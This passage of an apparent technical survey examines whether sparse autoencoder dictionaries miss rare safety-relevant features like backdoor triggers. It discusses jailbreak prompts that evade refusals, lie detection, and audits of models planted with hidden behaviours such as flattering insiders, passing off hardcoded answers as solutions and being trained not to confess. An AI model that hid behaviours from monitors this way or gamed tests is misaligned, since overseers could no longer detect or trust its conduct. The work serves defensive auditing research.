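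An attribution graph is useful to an auditor because it describes one prompt instead of an average. If an SAE had no latent for the trigger in the running example, a graph for a prompt containing the trigger would show the error node strongly influencing the planted behaviour. The auditor would know that the dictionary was missing something important, and where, but not what.

Ameisen and colleagues found a real case of this. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-searching malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Latents related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising because the prompt was so unlike typical text, but people who want to evade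 a model's safeguards have good reason to write such prompts.

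## Tests for particular safety-relevant concepts

An error node can show an auditor that the dictionary missed something on one prompt. To test whether the dictionary loses a particular concept in general, a researcher can collect examples with and without the concept, train a detector on the activations, and measure how much worse it performs when given only the dictionary's reconstructions. Unlike reconstruction scores, this test requires labelled examples. But it can detect the loss of a concept that is rare in ordinary text, because the researcher chooses how many examples of it to include.

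### Four detectors for one concept

The usual detector is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers train a separate probe on each of four inputs from the same examples: the full activation $x$, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the latents $f(x)$ and the SAE error $x-\hat{x}$. A common score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the probe ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

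The inputs are closely related. Because the activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error, the score of any probe with weights $w$ splits into two parts:

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\hat{x} + w\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

The decoder is linear, so any probe on the reconstruction is also a probe on the latents, with weights $W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}w$. Given enough training data, a probe on all the latents should therefore do at least as well as one on the reconstruction. Researchers often use $k$-sparse probing, which limits the probe to $k$ latents. This tests whether the dictionary represents the concept compactly enough for a person to find it.

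| Activation | Reconstruction | A few latents | SAE error | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Near chance | The dictionary represents the concept compactly |
| High | High | Low | Any | The information survives but is spread over many latents |
| High | Low | Low | High | The dictionary has lost the concept |
| High | High | High | High | The dictionary captures the concept incompletely, or the error tracks something that accompanies it |
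| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | A linear probe finds no evidence of the concept at this layer |

If a dictionary has no latent for the trigger in the running example, probes on the activation and the error detect the trigger perfectly, while probes on the reconstruction and the latents do no better than chance. If a latent instead recovers 90% of the trigger's length, the reconstruction has a component of 4.5 along the trigger's direction and the error has a component of 0.5. Probes on either the reconstruction or the error could still detect the trigger perfectly, because the component is zero on all other tokens. A high probe score on the error is therefore evidence of lost information only if probes score lower on the reconstruction than on the activation.

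The comparison also needs controls. An activation has thousands of entries, so a probe with a few hundred training examples can separate almost any two groups of them. If the probe is retrained on randomly shuffled labels, its score on new examples should fall to chance. If it doesn't, information has leaked from the training set into the test set. The researcher should also try to detect the concept from text length alone and from the norm (vector length) of the activation or error alone. SAEs reconstruct activations from unfamiliar text badly, so the size of the error might separate two groups of texts even if its direction carried no information about the concept. Comparing the probe with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, tests whether the probe detects more than vocabulary.

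In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a misleading latent. It distinguished human text from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI passages more often ended in a full stop and human passages in a space.

### Harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a version of this test for harmful intent, meaning the user is asking for something harmful. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The label depended on the request, not the model's response, so a harmful request still counted as harmful if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

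The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks. Other examples contained harmful-looking text but asked only for a harmless task, such as counting the words in it. The unfamiliar test set came from other datasets, including one of requests that look toxic but aren't, and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not appear in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 familiar test examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

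Linear probes on the full activation reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar examples and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents did nearly as well as the full probe on familiar examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Finetuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap.

For the reconstructions, Smith and colleagues report how much AUROC the probe lost compared with one on the full activation.

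| SAE | Loss on training examples | Loss on familiar test examples | Loss on unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar examples as on familiar ones. In the unfamiliar set, the share of pairs in which the probe ranked a harmless request above a harmful one rose from less than one in 1,000 to about one in 20. An evaluator who tested only familiar jailbreaks would probably have concluded that the reconstruction preserved everything relevant.

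This is direct evidence that an SAE can discard safety-relevant information, but it does not establish why. The reconstruction may lack a direction that the probe needs for the new jailbreaks, or preserve it so weakly that a probe trained on reconstructions relies on other cues that do not generalize to those jailbreaks. A probe trained on the SAE error might help distinguish these explanations, but Smith and colleagues did not train one.

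One possible cause is that the SAE saw too few harmful requests in its training text. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's finetuning data did not significantly change the results, which counts somewhat against this explanation, although the paper describes its comparisons as noisy.

The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues say the probing results alone would not have justified this, but that other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for probing, steering and removing knowledge. The team still sees some use for SAEs. In this project, the researchers learned from the latents that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and they corrected the formatting before training their final probes. The correction also helped the full-activation probes, which makes the comparison a little unfair to SAEs.

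### What the objections leave standing

Sam Marks, a co-author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected in the comments that even a perfect SAE might fail this test. Marks argued that sparse probing tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, and that they might not do so even if a dictionary contained every concept in the model. A member of the team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so a large gap between SAEs and ordinary probes still counts against SAEs.

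The objection is persuasive for the sparse probes but does not apply to the probes on reconstructions. Those could use everything the dictionary preserved, and they still did worse on unfamiliar examples.

Another commenter in the discussion with Marks argued that the comparison was unfair because a reconstruction contains less information than the activation. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) use the same argument in *Position* to explain why SAEs do badly at detecting known concepts. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it comes from, but this explains only why a loss is possible. An SAE could discard a fifth of the variance without losing any information about harmful intent, and the measured loss differed greatly between the two test sets.

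The commenter also suggested that the model might have its own concept that is close to harmful intent as the labels define it, but not identical. An SAE that learned the model's concept correctly would then look worse than it was. Smith and colleagues also say that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. These possibilities are a good reason not to expect a single latent for harmful intent. They matter less for finding out what the reconstruction discards, because the activation clearly contained enough information to identify the harmful requests.

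### Scarce examples, bad labels and new languages

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes are more useful when training conditions are poor. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained probes on the last token of each text. Their main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents.

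To avoid giving SAEs credit for winning a few tasks by luck, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on the test set. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach. The options were five ordinary classifiers trained on the full activation, with or without an SAE probe. The SAE probe adds value only if including it raises the final test score.

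With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would pick an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score would fall slightly. SAE probes also didn't meaningfully raise the average score with as few as two training examples, or when positive examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data. When labels are wrong or the test data differ from the training data, validation data would be misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both conditions.

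One latent detected whether an English text mentioned a living room with an AUROC of 0.99, and a language model described it as responding to mentions of living rooms. On French translations of the texts, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire at all on the French phrase. An auditor who relied on the description would think the dictionary covered the concept, but this latent covered mainly the English form.

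An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a learned way of combining tokens.

These results test whether SAEs are useful for classification, not whether their dictionaries contain rare features. If the main problem were missing latents for rare concepts, a wider dictionary should have helped, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that width mattered little. Most of the tasks involved fairly common concepts. Even in the most unbalanced condition, with 5% positive examples, the concept was 50,000 times as common as the trigger.

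Results for deception are similar. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares lie detectors trained on Gemma 2 27B's activations at one layer with detectors trained on SAE latents at the same layer. The detectors trained on latents scored slightly lower or the same on most datasets, although using latents improved some probes in a setting that combined deception with pressure to cause harm.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that latents explicitly labelled as deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. In insider-trading scenarios, however, other comparisons of latent activity revealed some clear patterns. The paper leaves open whether the labels were poor or the deception was spread over many latents. In either case, searching a dictionary for the word "deception" is not enough, and the dictionary also needs to be tested on examples of the behaviour.

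### Memorisation in the SAE error

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) applies a detector to the SAE error, which the harmful-intent study did not do. The task is to determine whether a given document was used to fine-tune a model. This is a privacy concern because someone who can do it could learn, for example, that a person's medical record was in the training data.

The researchers split each activation into its reconstruction and its error and trained detectors on each part. In Pythia models, detectors trained on the reconstruction performed worse than those trained on the full activation, and detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. Detectors trained on the error also outperformed those trained on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE they tested, across six model families. Norm, length, bag-of-words and shuffled-label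 controls did not explain the pattern.

Those controls make this a much stronger result than a high score on the error alone. Even if memorised documents produce errors of unusual length, for instance, that cannot fully explain the result. The ordering also held in several model families, so it is unlikely to be specific to one dictionary.

The result does not show that the missing information consists of rare features. Fine-tuning on a document might shift many directions slightly, leaving a signal that is faint but present on most of the document's tokens. If the SAE was trained before the fine-tuning, its dictionary also could not have learned the changes. Either possibility is still a problem for a safety method that edits only the latents and then adds the error back, because the edited activation keeps whatever is in the error.

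### Which benchmark scores deserve trust

Studies of harmful intent or memorisation each cover one concept, while SAEBench, built by Karvonen and colleagues, compares SAEs on many. They used it to evaluate more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably predict the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations somewhat worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity levels. Widening the SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every design, but for most designs it worsened several measures of how cleanly the SAEs separated concepts.

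One of these measures concerns feature absorption, which can leave a gap in a latent that otherwise looks reliable. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each would need to activate both to represent a pig. It can activate just one by building the mammal direction into the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent inactive on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason. The same could happen to a latent for harmful requests if one kind of request had its own latent. A monitor that watched only the general latent would miss that kind, even though the reconstruction would be just as good.

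Chanin's audit checked whether six of the SAEBench metrics themselves can be trusted. Besides following scores during training, Chanin repeated each evaluation with different random seeds and compared the scores with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data. Two metrics did badly:

- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents most relevant to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this damages only the probe for that class.
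- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the test, used earlier on whitened SAEs, of whether deleting latents can remove an unwanted link that a probe has learned.

At its standard setting of 10 deleted latents, TPP had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well the SAE's directions matched the true features. The correlation was higher (0.42) on tasks about features too rare to expect in the dictionary, where there should have been none. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 deleted latents, SCR's correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. Both TPP and SCR scores also fell during training with 500 deleted latents.

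The best of the metrics was a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five. With one latent, a difference of about 0.004 between two scores is reliable, compared with 0.035 for the original version. On artificial data, sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well for features the dictionary should contain. With one latent, it showed almost no correlation for individual features outside the dictionary, as it should.

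Even so, a high probing score is weak evidence that a dictionary is complete. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected the features inside its dictionary with over 99% accuracy, but the average match between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The version with 113 tasks was also poor at distinguishing between SAEs of the same design.

The audit weakens part of SAEBench's evidence, since TPP and SCR are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. The SCR gains from whitening and the SCR losses from KL finetuning also deserve less weight. But Matryoshka SAEs also led on the other three metrics, absorption, sparse probing and causal editing, so the main finding does not depend on TPP and SCR.

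### How many examples a rare concept needs

These benchmarks rely on concepts for which researchers can easily collect examples. Ordinary text is a poor source of examples of a rare concept. If a feature is present on a share $p$ of tokens and occurrences are independent, the chance of at least one in a random sample of $n$ tokens is $1-(1-p)^n$. For this chance to reach 95%, the sample must contain

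$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

tokens. The trigger occurs once per million tokens, so an auditor needs about 3 million for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A 95% chance of seeing it at least ten times takes nearly 16 million.

By the same formula, a latent that never fires on $n$ random tokens could still have a frequency as high as about $3/n$. Gao and colleagues would count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, but it could still fire on as many as about three in every 10 million.

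One occurrence is enough to show that a latent can fire, but not to measure how reliably it fires. If a probe found 90% of the trigger's occurrences in a sample of 100, the 95% margin of error would be about six percentage points. Collecting those 100 occurrences from random text would take around 100 million tokens. This assumes that the trigger occurs in the text and that someone can recognise it.

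As with prediction loss, an enriched test set, in which the concept is common, requires much less text. A researcher could insert the trigger into 1,000 prompts and keep a copy of each without it, whereas finding 1,000 occurrences in random text would take about a billion tokens. Matched prompts also prevent differences in formatting or subject matter from revealing the label, as the questions in the harmful-intent data might have.

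Scores from an enriched set need some care when applied to ordinary use. The share of true cases that a probe finds and the share of harmless cases it flags can both carry over, if the examples are realistic. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, does not. Let $r$ be the share of true cases found and $q$ the share of harmless ones flagged. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,q}$$

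A probe with $r=1$ and $q=0.001$ has a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half triggers. On ordinary text it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real trigger, so its precision would be 0.1%. For half of its alarms to be real, $q$ would have to be about one in a million. Establishing a rate that low takes about 3 million harmless tokens without a false alarm, by the same calculation as before. Enrichment reduces the number of tokens needed to find positive examples, but not the number of harmless tokens needed to measure $q$.

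Averaging over concepts can also hide failures on rare ones. Suppose a test covers 100 concepts, and replacing activations with their reconstructions lowers AUROC by 0.001 on each of 90 common concepts and by 0.3 on each of 10 rare ones. The average loss is only 0.031. It would be more informative to group the concepts by their frequency in the SAE's training text and report the loss for each group, using the same number of positive examples for every concept.

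Such a breakdown would show how a concept's frequency relates to whether the reconstruction preserves information about it in any form, whereas the comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet considered only whether the concept had a dedicated latent. If the loss grew steadily as concepts became rarer, an auditor would have some reason to expect an even larger loss for concepts rarer than any tested. This would be an extrapolation, and a planted trigger might not follow the same pattern as animal names.

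### Concepts nobody has thought to name

Every test so far needs someone to specify the concept in advance. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for SAEBench. Its labelled tests cover a small part of what a language model represents and only a fraction of each dictionary's latents. A safety auditor may be most worried about something that no one has thought to label.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. They point out that SAEs have often lost to simpler methods in probing, steering and unlearning, where the researcher starts with a known concept. The tasks where SAEs have done well involve finding concepts that the researcher didn't specify in advance.

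One example is a method for finding what predicts an outcome, such as how much attention a news headline gets. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selects latents that predict the outcome, and has a language model describe them. According to Peng and colleagues, this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. A similar analysis of human feedback data, which developers use to train chatbots, found that people sometimes favoured toxic responses.

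They also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than as a detector, where it causes errors directly. Once a latent has suggested a concept, the researcher can label new examples of it and check the hypothesis without the SAE. A misleading latent wastes some time, but the check should catch the mistake.

This is a good defence of using SAEs to generate hypotheses, but it addresses only false discoveries. If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, the SAE gives no hypothesis to check and no sign that one is missing. An incomplete list of patterns is still useful to a social scientist, but an auditor who wants to conclude that a model has no backdoor needs to know what the list omits. The concepts in the examples above must also be common enough to predict an outcome across a dataset, and a trigger present on one token in a million would not be.

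Smith and colleagues largely agree that discovery is the more promising use, but they are unsure that SAEs do it better than methods that require fewer resources. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. He thinks more of the value comes from overseeing a known kind of reasoning when no dataset isolates it, such as whether a model reports what it believes or what it expects people to believe. The four-detector test would also be difficult to apply there, because it needs examples that separate these two kinds of report.

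### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test discovery by planting a behaviour in a model and asking an auditor to find it without being told what it is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 behaviours included flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and passing off hardcoded answers as complete solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in four ways, combining two kinds of training data with two methods of training the model not to confess.

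The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

For the SAE tool, they ran the model on 50 generic prompts and recorded the 50 most active latents at each token. They discarded tokens whose latents did not seem to share a theme, since these probably reflected noise, and gave the agent the rest. Overall, the SAE tool provided little benefit for any type of model. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second language model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue.

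The SAE did help in one case, with one of the models that had learned to express scepticism about regulating AI when users mentioned specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. Other tools did better on the same model, with up to 15 successes.

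In another case, the dictionary had relevant latents but the agent did not use them. On the model that hardcoded its answers to programming tests, the SAE tool returned latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and did not identify the behaviour. A missing latent would have led to the same result, so the success rate alone does not show whether the dictionary lacked a relevant latent or the agent failed to follow up on one.

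The case study closest to a trigger involved a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Neither the SAE nor any other tool that examined the model's internals helped. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when a tool had the model generate possible user messages, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. Generic prompts probably never mentioned such an affiliation, so even a perfect latent for it would not have fired. The trigger in the running example would be far harder to find this way. If the 50 prompts contained 5,000 tokens in total and triggers occurred at their usual rate, the chance of seeing one would be about 0.5%.

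Sheshadri and colleagues cite a similar, earlier game in which three of four teams of human auditors identified a hidden objective that a model had learned. Marks, who worked on that game, says that searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline. This makes the teams' success weaker evidence that SAEs were necessary, but it does not make SAEs redundant, because outside auditors often have no access to the training data.

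Most of the 14 behaviours involve ordinary subjects that a dictionary is likely to cover, so AuditBench mainly tests whether an agent can recognise relevant latents among many others. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than problems that emerge gradually in training, which would make these models unusually easy to audit. Because the planted behaviours are known, researchers could use the same models for the four-detector test, with prompts that do and do not trigger each behaviour. The probes would show whether the reconstruction had lost the relevant information, regardless of whether an auditor found it.

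## Training dictionaries to keep rare features

If a test shows that a dictionary has lost a concept, the next step is to train a better one. Widening the dictionary takes a lot of compute, because by the rule found in Claude 3 Sonnet, reaching concepts half as common takes about twice as many alive latents. Based on the ranking by $p(a^2-\lambda)$, it should take less compute to raise $p$ by training the SAE on text where the feature is more common. Researchers can also replace the average loss with one that gives more weight to badly reconstructed tokens. Whitening and end-to-end training change how much each direction counts, but they still average over tokens without giving the badly reconstructed ones more weight.

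### How much a change of text can help

Suppose a feature has frequency $p$ in ordinary text and $q$ in some special collection, and that the collection makes up a share $s$ of the SAE's training text. The feature's frequency in training is then

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,q$$

An auditor who knew the trigger in the running example could write documents that contain it once every 100 tokens. If these made up 1% of the training text, the trigger's frequency would rise from one in a million to about one in 10,000. By the Claude 3 Sonnet rule, a dictionary would then need about 10,000 alive latents, instead of a million, for an even chance of learning it.

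An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to guess what kind of text it appears in. Training the dictionary only on a domain that makes up a share $s$ of ordinary text raises a feature's frequency by a factor of at most $1/s$, reached only if the feature never occurs outside that domain. If the trigger appears only in code, and code is 5% of the text, training on code alone makes the trigger 20 times as common, but training on medical text alone removes it from the training data.

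More examples don't help the SAE learn a feature whose $a^2$ is below $\lambda$. Changing the SAE's training text also doesn't change the language model, so the SAE can't recover a direction for a concept if the model never formed one.

### The refusal direction in two kinds of text

The first section described an SAE trained on the small Qwen chat model. The same researchers trained a second one to see how much the training text matters. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, one from the Pile and the other from real conversations with chatbots. On chat text, the chat-trained SAE explained 81.2% of the variance and the Pile-trained one 75.4%.

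The two SAEs differed much more on refusal. The researchers reconstructed activations for 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and computed the refusal direction from the reconstructions. The chat-trained SAE's direction was much closer to the original. They then tried to rebuild the direction from a few latents. The Pile-trained SAE needed more than 32 latents to beat a single latent from the chat-trained SAE.

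That latent fired at the end of harmful requests. Removing its direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals on 100 harmful instructions slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest latent in the Pile-trained SAE seemed to respond to any mention of harm, and removing it worked less well.

The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for chat text preserved the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations for the Pile. Perhaps chat training mostly changes when existing features fire and creates few new ones.

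The experiment used one model with half a billion parameters and one SAE per condition, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Size may also explain part of it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines why training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave broadly. It describes an SAE that OpenAI trained on GPT-4o's base model, using ordinary pretraining text, and then applied to chat conversations. This SAE had 2.1 million latents, 64 times as many as the Qwen SAEs, and was trained on 136 billion tokens, 340 times as many. Villains and other harmful characters are common in ordinary text, so we could expect a general dictionary of that size to cover them.

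### Finding the right text from a few examples

An auditor may have only a few pages of relevant text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, propose a way to build a specialised SAE from such a sample. For physics, they did the following:

1. They took a seed set of about 9,200 tokens from physics papers.
2. They searched a large web collection for related passages and kept 13.9 million tokens.
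3. They finetuned an existing SAE for Gemma 2B, with 16,384 latents, on those passages.

They compared several search methods. Keyword search looks for passages that share words with the seed set, while dense retrieval looks for passages with a similar meaning by comparing numerical representations of the passages and the seed set. A third method reranks the results by whether a training step on each passage would also reduce the SAE's loss on the seed set.

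With L0 between 60 and 140, all of these methods gave a lower spliced loss on physics papers than finetuning on unselected web text. Keyword search and repeated training on the seed set did much worse on physics instructions, which are written in a different style. Dense retrieval did well on both papers and instructions, and reranking improved it only slightly. Results were similar for toxic text, with a seed set of 4,072 tokens.

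Muhamed and colleagues checked whether the SAE had learned rarer concepts by listing the ten tokens that each latent most promotes in the model's output. They counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered considerably more of the rare tokens. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because a latent that makes the model more likely to write a word doesn't necessarily fire when the concept is present.

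### The 12.5-point gain

Their best-known result comes from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The task is to tell professors from nurses, but the training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can succeed by detecting gender. The researchers trained such a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations, then deleted the latents that made it rely on gender. To specialise the SAEs, they retrieved 8 million tokens using five biographies as the seed set.

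The table gives the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of gender and profession. Retraining means fitting the classifier again after deleting the latents.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | |
| Latents deleted from general SAEs | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Latents deleted from specialised SAEs | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General SAEs cut to an eighth of their width | 48.6% | 57.1% |
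| The same cut SAEs, specialised | 78.8% | 88.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced labels | 91.9% | |

The gain over the general SAEs is 12.5 percentage points, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as 12.5%. Retraining reduces it to half a percentage point. For the cut dictionaries, the gain is much larger and remains after retraining, which suggests that specialising helps most when the original dictionary lacks latents needed for the task.

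It is weak evidence about rare features because gender is not rare in biographies, most of which contain "he" or "she" many times. The researchers also used labels from a balanced set to choose which latents to delete, and the last row shows that training directly on those labels can produce a better classifier.

### Medical text from the start

*Resurrecting the Salmon* describes SAEs trained only on medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The dataset had about 195,000 question-and-answer pairs, or roughly 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than the corresponding Gemma Scope SAEs at every L0. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while the examples from Gemma Scope included latents for the word "often" and for forms of "get".

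About 183,000 of the examples came from a single dataset of medical entrance-exam questions. The researchers put all the text in a uniform format so that few SAE latents would encode layout. This is sensible, but it means some of the advantage could disappear on clinical notes or conversations with patients.

The small error that remained doesn't establish their conclusion that SAEs of reasonable size "can truly learn all required features for said domain". A disease mentioned on 50 of the 50 million tokens is as rare in this text as the trigger is in the running example, and an SAE could lack a feature for it with almost no change in average error. Training on a narrow domain averages the error over more relevant text, but rare features still contribute little to that average.

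Fifty million tokens may also be too few. Ghosh and Mathai (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often came close to its final level with far less data than the latents needed to become reproducible. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and still only 29% did after 50 million. A specialised SAE trained on so little text could reconstruct activations well but have latents that would change substantially with more data.

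Ghosh and Mathai also found that dictionaries trained on randomly chosen text generally had better reconstruction, while those trained on text chosen for diversity often had latents that were easier to describe. Someone who used reconstruction to choose the training text might therefore reject the more useful text.

### Adding latents without losing the old ones

Finetuning a dictionary on a new domain can damage what it has already learned. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, using a Qwen model and a billion tokens of United Nations debates. Their alternative, SAE Boost, leaves the first SAE unchanged, trains a small second one to predict the first one's error on the new text, and adds the two outputs. The second SAE has 1,024 latents, about five of which are active per token.

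| Method | Variance explained, UN debates | Variance explained, general text |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Full finetuning | 0.850 | 0.515 |
| SAE Boost | 0.774 | 0.719 |

Full finetuning is better if the auditor will only use the SAE on debates. On general text, the finetuned SAE explains over a quarter less than it did before. Muhamed and colleagues finetuned on far fewer tokens, so their SAEs probably lost less.

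Training on the error should also help rare features in theory. A common feature that the first SAE reconstructs well contributes almost nothing to the error, so it no longer competes for latents. But the error also includes the first SAE's mistakes on common features, and correcting those may lower the second SAE's loss more than learning a rare feature would. Koriagin and colleagues found that the new latents resembled the old ones less than latents added by other methods did, which suggests that many represent something new.

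### Tilting the average

All of these methods require someone to choose the domain. Changing the loss does not. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average of $N$ losses $\ell_1,\ldots,\ell_N$ with

$$\tilde{R}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{e^{t\ell_1}+e^{t\ell_2}+\cdots+e^{t\ell_N}}{N}$$

As the tilt $t$ approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, the formula approaches the largest loss. In training, each example's weight is proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$, so examples with large losses have more influence.

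For example, suppose dictionary A has losses of 1, 1, 2 and 8 on four tokens, and dictionary B has losses of 3, 3, 4 and 5. A has the lower average and B has the lower maximum.

| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss, A | Share of weight on A's worst token | Tilted loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 3.00 | 25% | 3.75 |
| 0.1 | 3.47 | 39% | 3.78 |
| 0.5 | 5.44 | 90% | 3.93 |
| 1 | 6.62 | 99.6% | 4.11 |
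| 5 | 7.72 | nearly 100% | 4.72 |
| Very large (maximum) | 8.00 | 100% | 5.00 |

Dictionary A is better at a tilt of 0.1, and B is better at 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that, for a class of simple models, raising a positive tilt never increases the best solution's largest loss or decreases its average loss. A dictionary trained with a positive tilt should therefore score slightly worse on the usual measures.

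Muhamed and colleagues found this pattern with a tiny language model trained on children's stories and an SAE of 64 latents. With a tilt of a billion, which in practice means minimising the maximum, the average error was slightly higher, but the error on rare tokens was lower and varied less. The latents also pointed in more varied directions. When Muhamed and colleagues finetuned their physics SAE with a tilt, its latents covered more of the rare tokens, and a language model's descriptions of the latents predicted their activity better. The spliced loss stayed competitive at an L0 between 85 and 100, but reconstruction got worse outside that range.

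They describe the result as a trade-off between precision and recall. Ordinary training gives specific latents that are good for fine control but miss some rare concepts, whereas tilted training gives broader latents that miss fewer. The evidence is mostly how often and how strongly the latents fire, which doesn't show how many cases of a particular rare concept each method would catch.

For a concept as rare as the trigger, making a latent slightly broader can add many more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the trigger appears once in a million tokens, and a latent catches half of the triggers and fires on one harmless token in a million. A third of its alarms are then real. If tilting made it catch every trigger but fire on ten harmless tokens in a million, only 9% of its alarms would be real. That could still suit an auditor who can check 11 tokens in every million, but not an automatic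 filter that blocks every token the latent fires on.

### What a tilted loss pays attention to

The tilt favours tokens with large errors, whether or not they are rare or important. In the running example, the average squared error is 20, and omitting the trigger raises the error on its token to about 45. With a tilt of 0.1, that token gets about 12 times the weight of one with an average error, which is a useful but modest improvement. Raising the tilt further can make things worse. At a tilt of 1, another token with an error of 60 would get more than three million times the weight of the trigger's token.

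That other token could be corrupted text, a strange string of symbols, or a token with massive activations, although removing the first principal component should help with the last of these. Li and colleagues use the same formula with a negative tilt for the opposite purpose, to keep noisy examples from influencing a model. The formula treats rare dangers and typing errors alike, so someone has to decide which kind of outlier the data contain.

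*Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan, 2025) shows a benefit and a drawback of a positive tilt, using artificial data in which 10% of the points are outliers. When the task was to detect the outliers, a positive tilt found more of them but also produced more false alarms, while a negative tilt missed about half. When the task was to fit a line to the other 90%, a positive tilt pulled the line towards the outliers.

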